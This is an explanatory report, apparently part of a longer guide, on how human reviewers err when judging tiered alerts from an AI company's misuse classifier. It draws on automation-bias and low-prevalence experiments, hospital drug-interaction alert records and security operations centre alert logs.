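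## Laboratory experiments: how reviewers err when a machine has flagged the case

A reviewer who opens an alert can make two mistakes. She can confirm a wrong flag, so that the would-be novelist loses his account, or she can close a harmful conversation because it came from a low tier and she expected to find nothing. Researchers who study automation bias, including Parasuraman and Manzey in their 2010 review, call following a machine's wrong advice an error of commission, and overlooking a problem because the machine gave no warning an error of omission. A company has to distinguish the two mistakes because a remedy for one can make the other worse. Reviewers who become more sceptical of flags, for example, will confirm fewer wrong ones but miss more harm.

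### Confirming a wrong flag

The clearest experiment comes from radiology. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was the work of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results:

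| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. 30% of the suggestions were wrong, close to the 25% of alerts that are false in the top tier of the worked example. However, the table doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone, and some of the gap comes from correct suggestions helping them.

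*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline. Wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below it. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer to a machine more when its advice is hard to check. Safety reviewers often face that difficulty.

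Explanations don't reliably help, and the review reports that they sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study, doctors answered once, saw a language model's answer, and answered again. When the model's answer was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the model's reasoning did not correct this. The estimates are too imprecise to show how large the effect was.

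There is much less evidence on content moderators. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a case study of content moderation, cites an experiment called *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*. The result in that title fits the medical findings. But none of these experiments compares moderators who see a classifier's score with moderators who judge unaided, so the case for hiding scores rests mostly on experiments with doctors and students.

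Wrong confirmations also distort the company's statistics. The top tier in the example has 40 alerts a day, 10 of them harmless. If reviewers confirm five of those ten, the company will record a precision of 35 out of 40, or 88%, when the true figure is 75%. If it then recalibrates the classifier on these verdicts, it will build the reviewers' mistakes into the new probabilities.

### Too much weight or too little

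People don't always follow a machine's advice. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019), 80 students inspected simulated products, half of them faulty, by judging the lengths of bars on a screen. Each student worked alone first and then with an aid that labelled every product "Sort out" or "Pass". One aid was right 90% of the time and the other 70%. Half the students found out after each decision whether it was correct.

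The table shows accuracy, converted from the published sensitivity scores, for a person who favours neither answer. Students working alone were about 81% accurate by the same conversion.

| Aid | Aid alone | Student with aid, no feedback | Student with aid and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 90% | 84% | 89% |
| Weaker | 70% | 79% | 79% |

Students did significantly worse with the weaker aid than without it, and feedback made no difference. With the better aid, they improved significantly only if they got feedback, and they would still have done slightly better by copying the aid every time. Doctors may underuse good advice too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning about written cases, although the model did well on its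 own.

Wiczorek and Meyer had expected overconfidence to explain why people neglect good aids, but students' confidence in their own work did not predict how far they followed the aid. The researchers now suspect that people treat an aid as a teammate, following some of its advice even if it is poor and contributing something themselves even if the aid would do better alone. They conclude that people and aids should share a decision only if they use different information or reason in different ways. A safety reviewer meets that condition if she can see earlier flags on the account and messages that the classifier didn't score, but she has less to add if she sees only the flagged passage.

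### Missing what is rare

In low tiers, the greater danger is a miss. Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people who search images for a target miss it far more often when it is rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and reports that making targets rarer can by itself raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40% or more. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly.

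Professionals did not differ significantly from novices in this analysis. The average shift may be too high, because small studies reported the largest effects and more than half of the eligible results lacked the necessary data. But the problem also occurs in real work. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, an article on a study by Evans and colleagues, reports that mammogram readers missed 30% of cancers in a clinical setting, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

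It is reasonable to want more evidence when harm is rare, but a reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible will then miss most of the harm in the bottom tier. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, gives an idea of how much. Suppose a reviewer who leans towards neither answer would recognise 84% of harmful conversations and wrongly confirm 16% of harmless ones, which is a sensitivity (d′) of 2. The amount of extra evidence that minimises the expected cost of her mistakes is:

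c = [ln(harmless ÷ harmful) − ln(cost of a miss ÷ cost of a wrong confirmation)] ÷ d′

If c is zero, she leans towards neither answer. A positive c means she needs extra evidence to call a conversation harmful, and a negative c means she needs less. The table applies the formula to one day's alerts in the worked example.

| Tier | Harmful recognised, equal costs | Harmless confirmed, equal costs | Harmful recognised, a miss 10 times as bad | Harmless confirmed, a miss 10 times as bad |
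|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 28 of 30 | 3 of 10 | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Middle | 16 of 30 | 5 of 190 | 27 of 30 | 42 of 190 |
| Bottom | 2 of 30 | 1 of 4,800 | 10 of 30 | 41 of 4,800 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every tier. But if she treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, she confirms almost a third of the harmless conversations in the top tier and misses 28 of the 30 harmful ones in the bottom tier. If she treats a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm, she still misses 20 of those 30. At ten minutes an alert, reading the whole bottom tier would take about 800 hours a day, or at least 80 hours for each harmful conversation she catches. The earlier cost calculation assumed that a routine review always prevents 80% of the harm, which looks far too optimistic for this tier.

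Real reviewers may lean more or less than the formula implies. Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled used target rates between 2% and 5%. Mitroff and Biggs studied rarer targets, using data from people playing a baggage-screening game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

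Mitroff concluded that people adjust to how often each particular item appears. Reviewers can therefore miss a rare kind of harm even in a tier with good overall precision. For example, if nearly all the true alerts in a queue are fraud, reviewers may become good at recognising fraud but miss the one alert about a planned attack.

Some misses happen because people never look at the target. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked the eyes of 32 students as they searched for rare letters. Without any remedy, the students missed 32% of the targets, and in more than half of those cases they had not looked at the target. A reviewer skimming a long conversation could skip the message that matters in the same way. In *You shall not pass*, a study of fake IDs, people made more errors when fakes were rare, and they made those errors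 with comparatively high confidence. A company therefore can't count on reviewers to escalate the cases they get wrong, because they may not doubt those decisions.

### When the definition of harm widens

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from purple to blue. As blue dots became rarer, students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Other participants widened their judgment of which faces were threatening in the same way. In the experiment closest to safety review, people acting as members of an ethics board judged 240 research proposals. As unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

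The change appeared even when the researchers told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and even when they asked and paid people to be consistent.

As targets become rarer, people seem to become stricter or more lenient depending on whether they get feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, analysed 51 people who judged dots with and without feedback. As the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people called fewer ambiguous dots blue when they were told after each answer whether they were right, and more when they weren't told. The researchers suggest that people who get feedback notice their false alarms and answer "yes" less often, while people without it notice only that they keep answering "no" and compensate by answering "yes" more often.

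The widening is less consistent in tasks that resemble professional work. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked medical professionals and novices to spot blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report rare abnormal cells, though professionals less so. Without feedback, neither group shifted much. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, judgements without feedback moved slightly towards a wider definition, but the change was not statistically significant.

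Some replications have failed. In a March 2026 comment on a replication site run by FORRT, an open-science group, Lukas Röseler wrote that he had reproduced the analysis of the first dot experiment, but that a student he supervised had failed to replicate the experiment with online participants. Svoboda and Metskas (2024) of Clearer Thinking, an organisation that reruns psychology experiments, tested a related finding about judgements of body size on 201 women and found no significant effect. They consider this weak evidence against the theory, because participants saw few of the ambiguous bodies on which the effect was most likely to appear. *Biased judgments of emotion are resistant to changes in the prevalence of anger* (McDonagh and Sweeny, 2025) also reports a result that fits poorly with the experiment on threatening faces.

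Safety reviewers seldom learn whether they were right, which would tend to widen their definition of a violation. But Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe note that people who know a target is rare become reluctant to report it even without feedback. A tier label can give reviewers that knowledge, and a reviewer who knows that fewer than 1% of bottom-tier alerts are harmful will probably close too many of them. A reviewer working through an unlabelled queue with a vague policy is more likely to start treating borderline conversations as violations. In the bottom tier, one extra percentage point of wrong confirmations would affect 48 users a day, more than the number of harmful conversations there. Reference examples may not prevent the shift towards a wider definition, because showing people examples did not change it in control experiments by Lyu, Levari and colleagues.

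### Should reviewers see the score?

A company could hide the score and tier until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement, then reveal them and let her reconsider. Her first judgement would be independent of the classifier's output, and the company could combine it with the score. For the reviewer who recognises 84% of harmful conversations and wrongly confirms 16% of harmless ones, a verdict of "harmful" multiplies the odds of harm by about 5.3 if her errors are unrelated to the classifier's. The conversation is then 94% likely to be harmful if it came from the top tier, 46% if from the middle tier and 3% if from the bottom tier.

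Given these figures, the company shouldn't discard the tier. Most of the bottom-tier conversations that this reviewer called harmful would still be harmless, so closing accounts on her word alone would be a mistake. The tier is more useful for deciding how to act on her verdict than for helping her reach it.

None of the experiments above tests this procedure for reviewers. The doctors who judged rare blood diseases gave their own answers before seeing the model's, and some still changed to a worse one. The company should keep the first judgement on record even if the reviewer revises it. If the second step takes a minute per case, it adds 260 minutes a day for the top and middle tiers. Reviewers also lose some help from a good classifier during the first reading, and a separate urgent queue would reveal the tier anyway. On balance, a company should let the tier set the order and deadline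 of reviews but hide the score at first. When it later shows reviewers a number, the tier's observed precision is less misleading than a raw score such as the novelist's 0.84.

### Written reasons and second readers

Requiring a written reason might stop a reviewer from closing alerts by habit, but the closest experiments are discouraging. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts to make people search more carefully, including a forced delay before they could answer. In one study they describe, participants had to pick the item that looked most like the target, which eliminated the extra misses. But when Gillies and Kosovicheva then asked people whether the item they had picked really was a target, they were again reluctant to say yes.

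A reviewer who has to quote the most suspicious message might therefore find the right one and still dismiss it. The quotation would at least give a second reader something to check quickly. If each quotation takes two minutes to write, reviewers would spend more than seven extra hours a day on the middle tier's 220 alerts.

Results for second readers are mixed. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a laboratory mammogram task in which pairs missed significantly fewer targets than single readers. Wolfe and colleagues found no such benefit, but their two searchers worked together, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, so the study is a poor test of independent reading. If two readers each miss 30% of harmful conversations and their errors are unrelated, together they miss 9%. But they are likely to miss many of the same conversations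 if both see the same low tier label.

Reading every top-tier and middle-tier alert twice would take another 2,600 minutes a day. It would also increase wrong confirmations if one reader's "harmful" were enough for a penalty. Sending only confirmed cases to a second reader takes much less time and protects wrongly flagged users, but it can't catch harm that the first reader missed. Readers could also be assigned different kinds of harm to look for. Menneer and colleagues found that this reduced misses of rare targets compared with asking one person to look for everything.

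### Planted test cases

Many airports show their baggage screeners fictional threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that the system projects stored pictures of guns, knives or bombs onto X-ray images of real bags. This makes threats more common, gives screeners feedback and lets the airport measure how many they find. A company could plant harmful conversations in its review queues for the same reasons. It could then measure how much its reviewers miss, which it can't do from their ordinary verdicts.

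Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. These bursts also increased false alarms. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the same approach worked with airport screeners, and that the improvement carried over to the next set of bags, where threats were rare again.

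Becker and colleagues spread the planted targets through the task instead. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of 250 images. Adding 50 planted images with feedback, in a burst or spread out, improved detection without a significant rise in false alarms, but students had a fifth more images to judge and spent about 8% longer on each image without a target. In the eye-tracking experiment, planted targets raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%. In the middle tier of the example, raising the share of harmful conversations from 14% to 30% would take 51 planted cases a day, which would add eight and a half hours of reading. The company would also have to exclude the planted cases from its precision figures and make sure that nobody reports a fictional user to the police.

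The choice of planted cases also matters. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, people became less likely to call a given dot blue. Planting only blatant violations could make borderline ones look harmless, especially if reviewers get no feedback. When Becker and colleagues had 160 students look for two letters, planting one of them did not improve detection of the other. A company would have to plant every kind of harm it wants reviewers to catch, including the rarest, and it can't plant a jailbreak it hasn't discovered.

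## Hospital records: what happened when alerts were tiered

Some hospital doctors have worked with alert tiers for more than 20 years, far longer than any laboratory experiment. The best records are of drug interaction alerts. When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's software checks it against the patient's other drugs and shows an alert if the combination is on a list of harmful pairs. The doctor can accept the alert, usually by cancelling the order or stopping the other drug, or override it. The alert and the response both happen in the same software, so the hospital can log them all.

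A safety reviewer who closes an alert is in a similar position to the doctor, but may dismiss alerts less readily. A drug alert challenges a decision the doctor has already made, whereas the reviewer has no stake in the user's conversation.

### Two Boston hospitals

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals over the year starting in February 2004. Both used the same interaction-checking service, but only one showed doctors the alerts in severity tiers.

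| | Tiered hospital | Untiered hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 31,876 | 39,474 |
| Accepted, all alerts | 29% | 10% |
| Accepted, most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Accepted, moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The 100% results from the software's design. Paterno had described the system earlier in her master's thesis, *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (2006). When a Level 1 alert appeared, the button for continuing with the new order stayed inactive until the doctor agreed to stop the other drug. An alert that nobody can override is called a hard stop. A conference slide on the comparison, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, labels the two figures "hard stop" and "not a hard stop".

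The 34% is more informative because it shows that, without a hard stop, doctors went ahead with about two-thirds of the combinations that the hospitals' own experts thought nobody should ever prescribe. But these alerts made up only 0.2% of the total, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin' the Web* (2009).

Paterno's thesis shows how the tiers worked in 31 clinics in the same hospital network during the same year.

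| Level | What the doctor had to do | Alerts | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop one of the drugs | 73 | 100%, by design |
| 2 | Stop one of the drugs or give a reason | 3,770 | 46% |
| 3 | Nothing, as the alert was for information only | 12,760 | Not measured |

Each level had its own response, as decision theory recommends, and more than three-quarters of the alerts interrupted nobody.

### What the middle tier shows

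The moderately severe alerts are better evidence for tiering, because doctors at both hospitals could override them. Doctors accepted 29% of these alerts at the tiered hospital and 10% at the untiered one, Brigham and Women's. But tiering changed several things at once. At Brigham and Women's, doctors had to respond to every alert and type a reason for each override. The tiered version displayed mild alerts without interrupting and let doctors choose a reason from a list. According to the conference slide, doctors accepted more alerts because fewer interruptions meant less alert fatigue. If so, the benefit came from not interrupting doctors with mild alerts, and the severity labels may have added little.

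The hospitals also had different ordering systems, staff and patients, and the study didn't compare acceptance at the tiered hospital before and after it introduced tiers. Such differences can greatly affect acceptance. With the same tiers and the same list of interactions, doctors accepted 46% of Level 2 alerts in the clinics and 29% in the hospital. That 17-point gap is nearly as large as the 19-point gap between the tiered and untiered hospitals.

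The definition of acceptance is also narrow, because an alert counted as accepted only if the doctor stopped one of the drugs. In the clinics, doctors who kept both drugs most often gave the reason "Will monitor as recommended" (520 times), and they chose "Will adjust dose as recommended" another 228 times. Together these made up 69% of the reasons for keeping both drugs, so doctors may have followed the alert's advice in many of the cases counted as overrides.

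The reasons doctors gave are not fully reliable either. For one pair of drugs, a painkiller and a muscle relaxant, doctors said 27 times that they would adjust the dose as recommended, but when Paterno reproduced the alert, it contained no dose recommendation. Safety reviewers who have to pick a reason from a list could also choose whichever option closes the alert.

### Switching off the middle tier

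Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore dropped a tier altogether in January 2014, when it stopped showing alerts for drug interactions of intermediate severity and kept only those for severe interactions. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight et al., 2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after it.

| | Before | After |
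|---|---|---|
| Drug orders | 241,915 | 245,757 |
| Orders with at least one alert of any kind | 25.6% | 16.0% |
| Of those, orders the doctor erased | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| Interaction alerts that appeared alone | 19,217 | 4,461 |
| Of those, accepted | 398 (2.1%) | 175 (3.9%) |

Acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled, but doctors may not have changed their behaviour. If they had already been accepting 3.9% of the roughly 4,460 severe alerts and 1.5% of the roughly 14,760 intermediate ones before the change, the average would have been 2.1%, as observed. Removing the intermediate alerts would have raised the average to 3.9% even if doctors paid no more attention than before. Knight and colleagues couldn't separate the two levels in the earlier data, and they acknowledge that acceptance of severe alerts alone might not have changed.

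Other kinds of alert are a better test of alert fatigue because the hospital didn't change their rules. If doctors had been ignoring these alerts because there were too many interaction alerts, acceptance should have risen. Acceptance of duplicate prescription alerts stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. Knight and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which reducing alerts left the acceptance rate unchanged, and two that found no link between the number of alerts and acceptance.

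The published rates imply that doctors erased about 3,300 orders after an alert in the first period and 2,900 in the second. Doctors saw alerts on about 60 fewer orders for each erasure that no longer happened. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many of those erasures would have prevented harm to patients, which the study did not measure. It also couldn't determine whether doctors later placed an erased order again.

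If an AI company drops its weakest tier, the share of alerts that reviewers confirm will also rise automatically. To compare results before and after the change, the company should count only alerts that score above the new threshold in both periods.

### "Very severe" alerts that doctors overrode

At University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, a panel of doctors and pharmacists sorts drug interactions into three groups. A "very severe" alert interrupts the doctor, who must type a reason and confirm it with a password to continue. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022) counted 38,409 of these alerts in two years and found that doctors overrode 88.2% of them.

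Two kinds of drug interaction produced about 82% of the alerts. Half of all alerts came from prescribing a newer type of blood thinner together with another blood thinner. The software raised an alert if the two prescriptions fell within seven days of each other, even if the patient never took both at once. Most of these patients were switching from one drug to the other. Another 32% of alerts involved pairs of drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm by lengthening the QT interval, which doctors measure on an electrocardiogram. The software didn't check the patient's QT interval, so it raised the alert even when the interval was normal.

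Pharmacists later reviewed 14,320 of the overrides. They advised a change in 453 (3.2%) and took no action on the rest. The figures for individual interactions are more worrying than these overall figures.

| Interaction | Alerts | Doctors overrode | Reviewed overrides where pharmacists advised a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor Xa inhibitor (a blood thinner) with another blood thinner | 16,859 | 92.4% | 1.1% |
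| Certain heart-rhythm drugs with another drug that lengthens the QT interval | 6,547 | 80.6% | 3.2% |
| Certain statins with certain antibiotics | 1,287 | 86.6% | 12.6% |
| A drug with another that speeds up its breakdown (through the enzyme CYP3A4) | 342 | 92.4% | 17.8% |

Doctors overrode the first and last kinds equally often, although pharmacists found a problem about 16 times as often in the last kind. The figure for the last kind rests on only 107 reviewed overrides, but the difference would still be large if the true rate were half as high. This may be because doctors had learned from thousands of false blood-thinner alerts to override "very severe" alerts in general. In a safety queue, reviewers who see many false alerts about fiction could likewise start dismissing the few about real plans.

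In American clinics, an alert's severity level made little difference to whether clinicians accepted it. Isaac, Weissman and colleagues (2009), in *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, analysed 233,537 alerts shown to 2,872 clinicians in three states. Clinicians accepted 10.4% of high-severity drug interaction alerts, 7.3% of moderate ones and 7.1% of low ones. The top tier held 61.6% of the interaction alerts, so a high-severity label did little to single out those that deserved special attention. Within that tier, acceptance ranged from 2.2% to 43.1% depending on the drugs, so clinicians were distinguishing among alerts that had the same severity rating.

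### How a top tier fills with false alerts

Hospitals usually buy their lists of drug interactions from companies that don't know the patients. Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues (2013), in *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, reviewed 20 years of literature and consulted a panel of experts. The panel considered the probability of harm as important as its severity, but harder to judge without information about the patient. A list can include a combination because it is sometimes fatal, but it can't account for a particular patient's normal heart rhythm. As a result, most alerts in the tier for grave interactions are false.

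There is no agreement on which drug interactions belong in the top tier. Phansalkar and colleagues found that commercial lists overlap little on which interactions are significant, and that there is no standard number of severity levels. The US Veterans Administration used two levels, and First DataBank, a major supplier of drug lists, used three.

Moving an alert down a tier is also harder than adding an alert. Knight and colleagues knew of no lawsuit over an alert that had been turned off, but they mention that hospitals fear one. Users may also disagree about which alerts are useless. In a survey of doctors at Leuven, 36% of those who answered one question named the blood-thinner combination as the least useful alert, and 31% of those who answered another named it as the most useful. Only about one in ten doctors responded, so the percentages may not be representative.

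Regular review can reverse some of this. *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels* (Parke, Santiago and colleagues, 2015) describes a panel that reviewed the 201 most frequent interaction alerts at a medical center and lowered the severity of 99. Doctors also tend to accept a larger share of alerts when the list is more selective. *Improving acceptance of computerized prescribing alerts in ambulatory care* (Shah, Seger and colleagues, 2006) covers Boston-area practices where only 29% of drug alerts interrupted the doctor, and doctors accepted 67% of those. The study had no comparison group and included alerts other than interactions, so it can't show how much the more selective list contributed to that rate.

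Cutting the list can also lose real cases. Knight and colleagues cite a study of heart-rhythm alerts, which found that limiting them to the most obviously risky drugs would not improve precision and would identify fewer than half of the patients in danger. At Leuven, a better fix would be to check whether the patient is taking both drugs. A company could likewise improve its top tier by adding information, such as earlier flags on the account, before trying a higher threshold.

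### When an override is right

Most overrides in these records were probably sensible. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* (2022) found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, doctors were already dealing with the risk or the alert wasn't relevant. In *Physicians' decisions to override computerized drug alerts in primary care*, doctors overrode 89.4% of high-severity interaction alerts. A review of 189 charts, which also covered allergy alerts, found three cases of harm from drugs after overrides and none where doctors had followed the alert. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out an important one.

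But a high override rate can also hide many mistakes. The review *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that intensive-care doctors override about 90% of interaction alerts, and that about 84% of those overrides seem appropriate. Out of 100 alerts, doctors therefore accept about 10 and override about 90, of which about 76 overrides seem appropriate and 14 do not. If all 10 accepted alerts deserved action, doctors missed about 14 of the 24 alerts that did, or 58%.

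The same calculation gives a very different result for Leuven. Doctors there accepted about 4,500 alerts. If the overrides that pharmacists reviewed were typical, about 1,070 of all overrides were mistakes, so doctors missed about 19% of the alerts that deserved action. Different people judged the overrides in the two cases, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, override rates can be nearly identical when the numbers of mistakes are very different.

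A company therefore can't judge its reviewers by how many alerts they close. Someone else has to read a sample of the closed alerts, as the Leuven pharmacists did. The pharmacists advised a change for about one in every 32 overrides they read, and doctors followed 79% of their advice. Their whole checking service, which also covers other prescribing problems, takes half a full-time post.

### Hard stops and stricter alerts

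If doctors override alerts that they should accept, a hospital can make overriding harder. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes a randomised trial of an alert for prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic that can make warfarin dangerous. Clinicians could override the alert only by entering one particular medical reason or phoning the pharmacist. The alert changed what they prescribed but also delayed treatment that four patients needed.

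Hard stops are better suited to drug interactions than to misuse. The hospital's software has a record of both drug orders, whereas a safety classifier only estimates what a user means, so closing every top-tier account automatically would punish some harmless users. A milder version would require a colleague's agreement before a reviewer could close a top-tier alert. This would take some staff time, but it would protect against careless dismissals without penalizing harmless users.

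Raising the threshold for alerts has produced better results in intensive care. The review of critically ill patients describes a study of 9,887 patients in several intensive-care units, where doctors saw only the drug-interaction alerts that were highly relevant to intensive care. Patients received 12–14% fewer high-risk drug combinations, and staff properly monitored more of the ones they did give. Patients also spent less time in intensive care.

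This evidence is stronger than an acceptance rate because it measures what happened to patients. It supports being strict about which alerts appear where people will see them, but it doesn't show whether several visible tiers work better than one. Laboratory experiments didn't settle that question either, since a strict single alarm sometimes did as well as a graded one.

### Alarms that sound again and again

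An interaction alert normally appears once, when a doctor places an order, while a bedside monitor checks a patient continuously and sounds an alarm whenever a measurement such as heart rate crosses a threshold. Patient Safety Solutions describes intensive-care staff who ignore some alarms because alarms go off constantly.

Even a low error rate produces many false alarms if a monitor checks often enough. Suppose a monitor checks six measurements once a minute, and each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. That is about 9 false alarms per patient a day, or 173 on a ward with 20 patients. If the monitor waited for two abnormal readings in a row before sounding an alarm, and errors were unrelated, the ward would get about one false alarm every six days. The real improvement would be smaller because errors are related. A loose sensor, for example, keeps producing bad readings. Waiting also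 delays true alarms, which matters more for a stopped heart than for a slow change in blood pressure.

Sepsis scores also have this problem, and it is hard to choose a threshold for them. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-records company Epic Systems, estimates the risk of sepsis from a patient's records. Each hospital has to set its own threshold for alerting staff.

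The first version of the Epic sepsis model performed poorly on admitted patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) cites earlier research that found a recall of 33% and a precision of 12% at standard thresholds. At those rates, the model would flag 33 of every 100 patients with sepsis and wrongly flag about 240 patients without it.

Hundreds of US hospitals now use the second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, which is good by the usual standards, but it had low precision and produced many alerts. Performance varied so much between institutions that the study recommends testing the model locally before relying on it.

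*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) shows that a model's measured performance depends on whether researchers count hospital stays or individual scores. At a threshold of 25, 14.5% of the hospital stays that the model flagged involved sepsis. The model scores each patient many times, and when the researchers counted each score separately, precision fell from that 14.5% to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

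An invented example shows how both precision figures can be right. Suppose the model flags 200 patients, and 29 of them develop sepsis. If each of the 29 triggers two alerts before the sepsis begins, and each of the other 171 triggers eight during a longer stay, staff receive 58 true alerts and 1,368 false ones. Precision is then 14.5% per patient but 4% per alert.

Chatbot users come back repeatedly too. If the would-be novelist discusses his stadium scene every evening for two weeks, a system that scores each conversation separately could send reviewers 14 alerts about one harmless person. A company should report precision per user as well as per alert. It can also group a user's alerts into one case, so that a reviewer who has already read about the thriller doesn't have to start over.

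The paper on the 2026 test in four health systems recommends silencing repeated alerts. Leuven does this in its pharmacists' queue: after a drug interaction is reviewed, alerts about it are silenced for that patient for 14 days. Silencing alerts about users is riskier because users can change their plans within a day. A safer rule would silence only alerts that resemble the one a reviewer has closed, and reopen the case if a new conversation reaches a higher tier or involves a different kind of harm.

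## Security operations centres: alert logs, interviews and ranking systems

The work of a security operations centre (SOC), which watches an organisation's systems for intruders, is the closest match to misuse review, because real attacks are rare among the alerts and an analyst can investigate before deciding what to do. Intruders, unlike drug interactions, also change to avoid detection, as do people who misuse chatbots.

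Detection tools raise an alert when activity matches a rule, such as one for repeated password guessing, and a central system collects the alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of analyst. The first level sorts incoming alerts, the second investigates those that look serious, and the third does forensic work and searches for attackers the tools missed.

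Even when an alert is correct and analysts escalate it, nobody may act on it. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes how this happened at the American retailer Target in 2013, when criminals stole customers' card data. Target's new malware detector raised an alarm, and the SOC in Bangalore escalated it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The detector could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. Most SOCs avoid automatic responses because acting on a false alarm could disrupt the business.

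### Alerts that are true but harmless

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools often raise false positives and 2 disagreed. Five agreed that the tools often miss attacks and six disagreed. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and senior managers, so the sample isn't representative.

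The interviews showed that "false positive" can mean two things. A false alarm is an alert raised when no security event has occurred. One analyst described a customer that sells "drop tables", probably folding tables. Each sale set off a rule for database attacks because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its rule but has a legitimate explanation. For example, a tool may report an outdated version of Java that a company has decided to keep. The analysts attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers.

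The would-be novelist's conversation is a benign trigger. The classifier correctly detected a question about getting a gun past stadium guards, so training it to ignore such questions would make it miss real plans. More context, such as earlier chapters of the thriller, would help more. A programmer who asks how to "kill a child process" sets off a false alarm, and the company should fix the classifier. If reviewers record both cases only as "not harmful", the company can't tell whether to add context or fix the classifier.

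Analysts at some SOCs that serve outside customers told Alahmadi and colleagues that they escalate many doubtful alerts because they fear blame or fines if they miss an attack. Reviewers at an AI company could refer too many users to the police for the same reason.

### One centre's alert log

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115.6 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, covering 1,329 days between 2018 and 2022. From December 2020 to July 2022, after the centre began blocking some sources automatically, its tools raised about 25,000 alerts a day. This blocking dealt with 45% of them, leaving nearly 14,000 a day for a team of nine. The researchers and two of the centre's analysts sorted the alerts from this period by cause.

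| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

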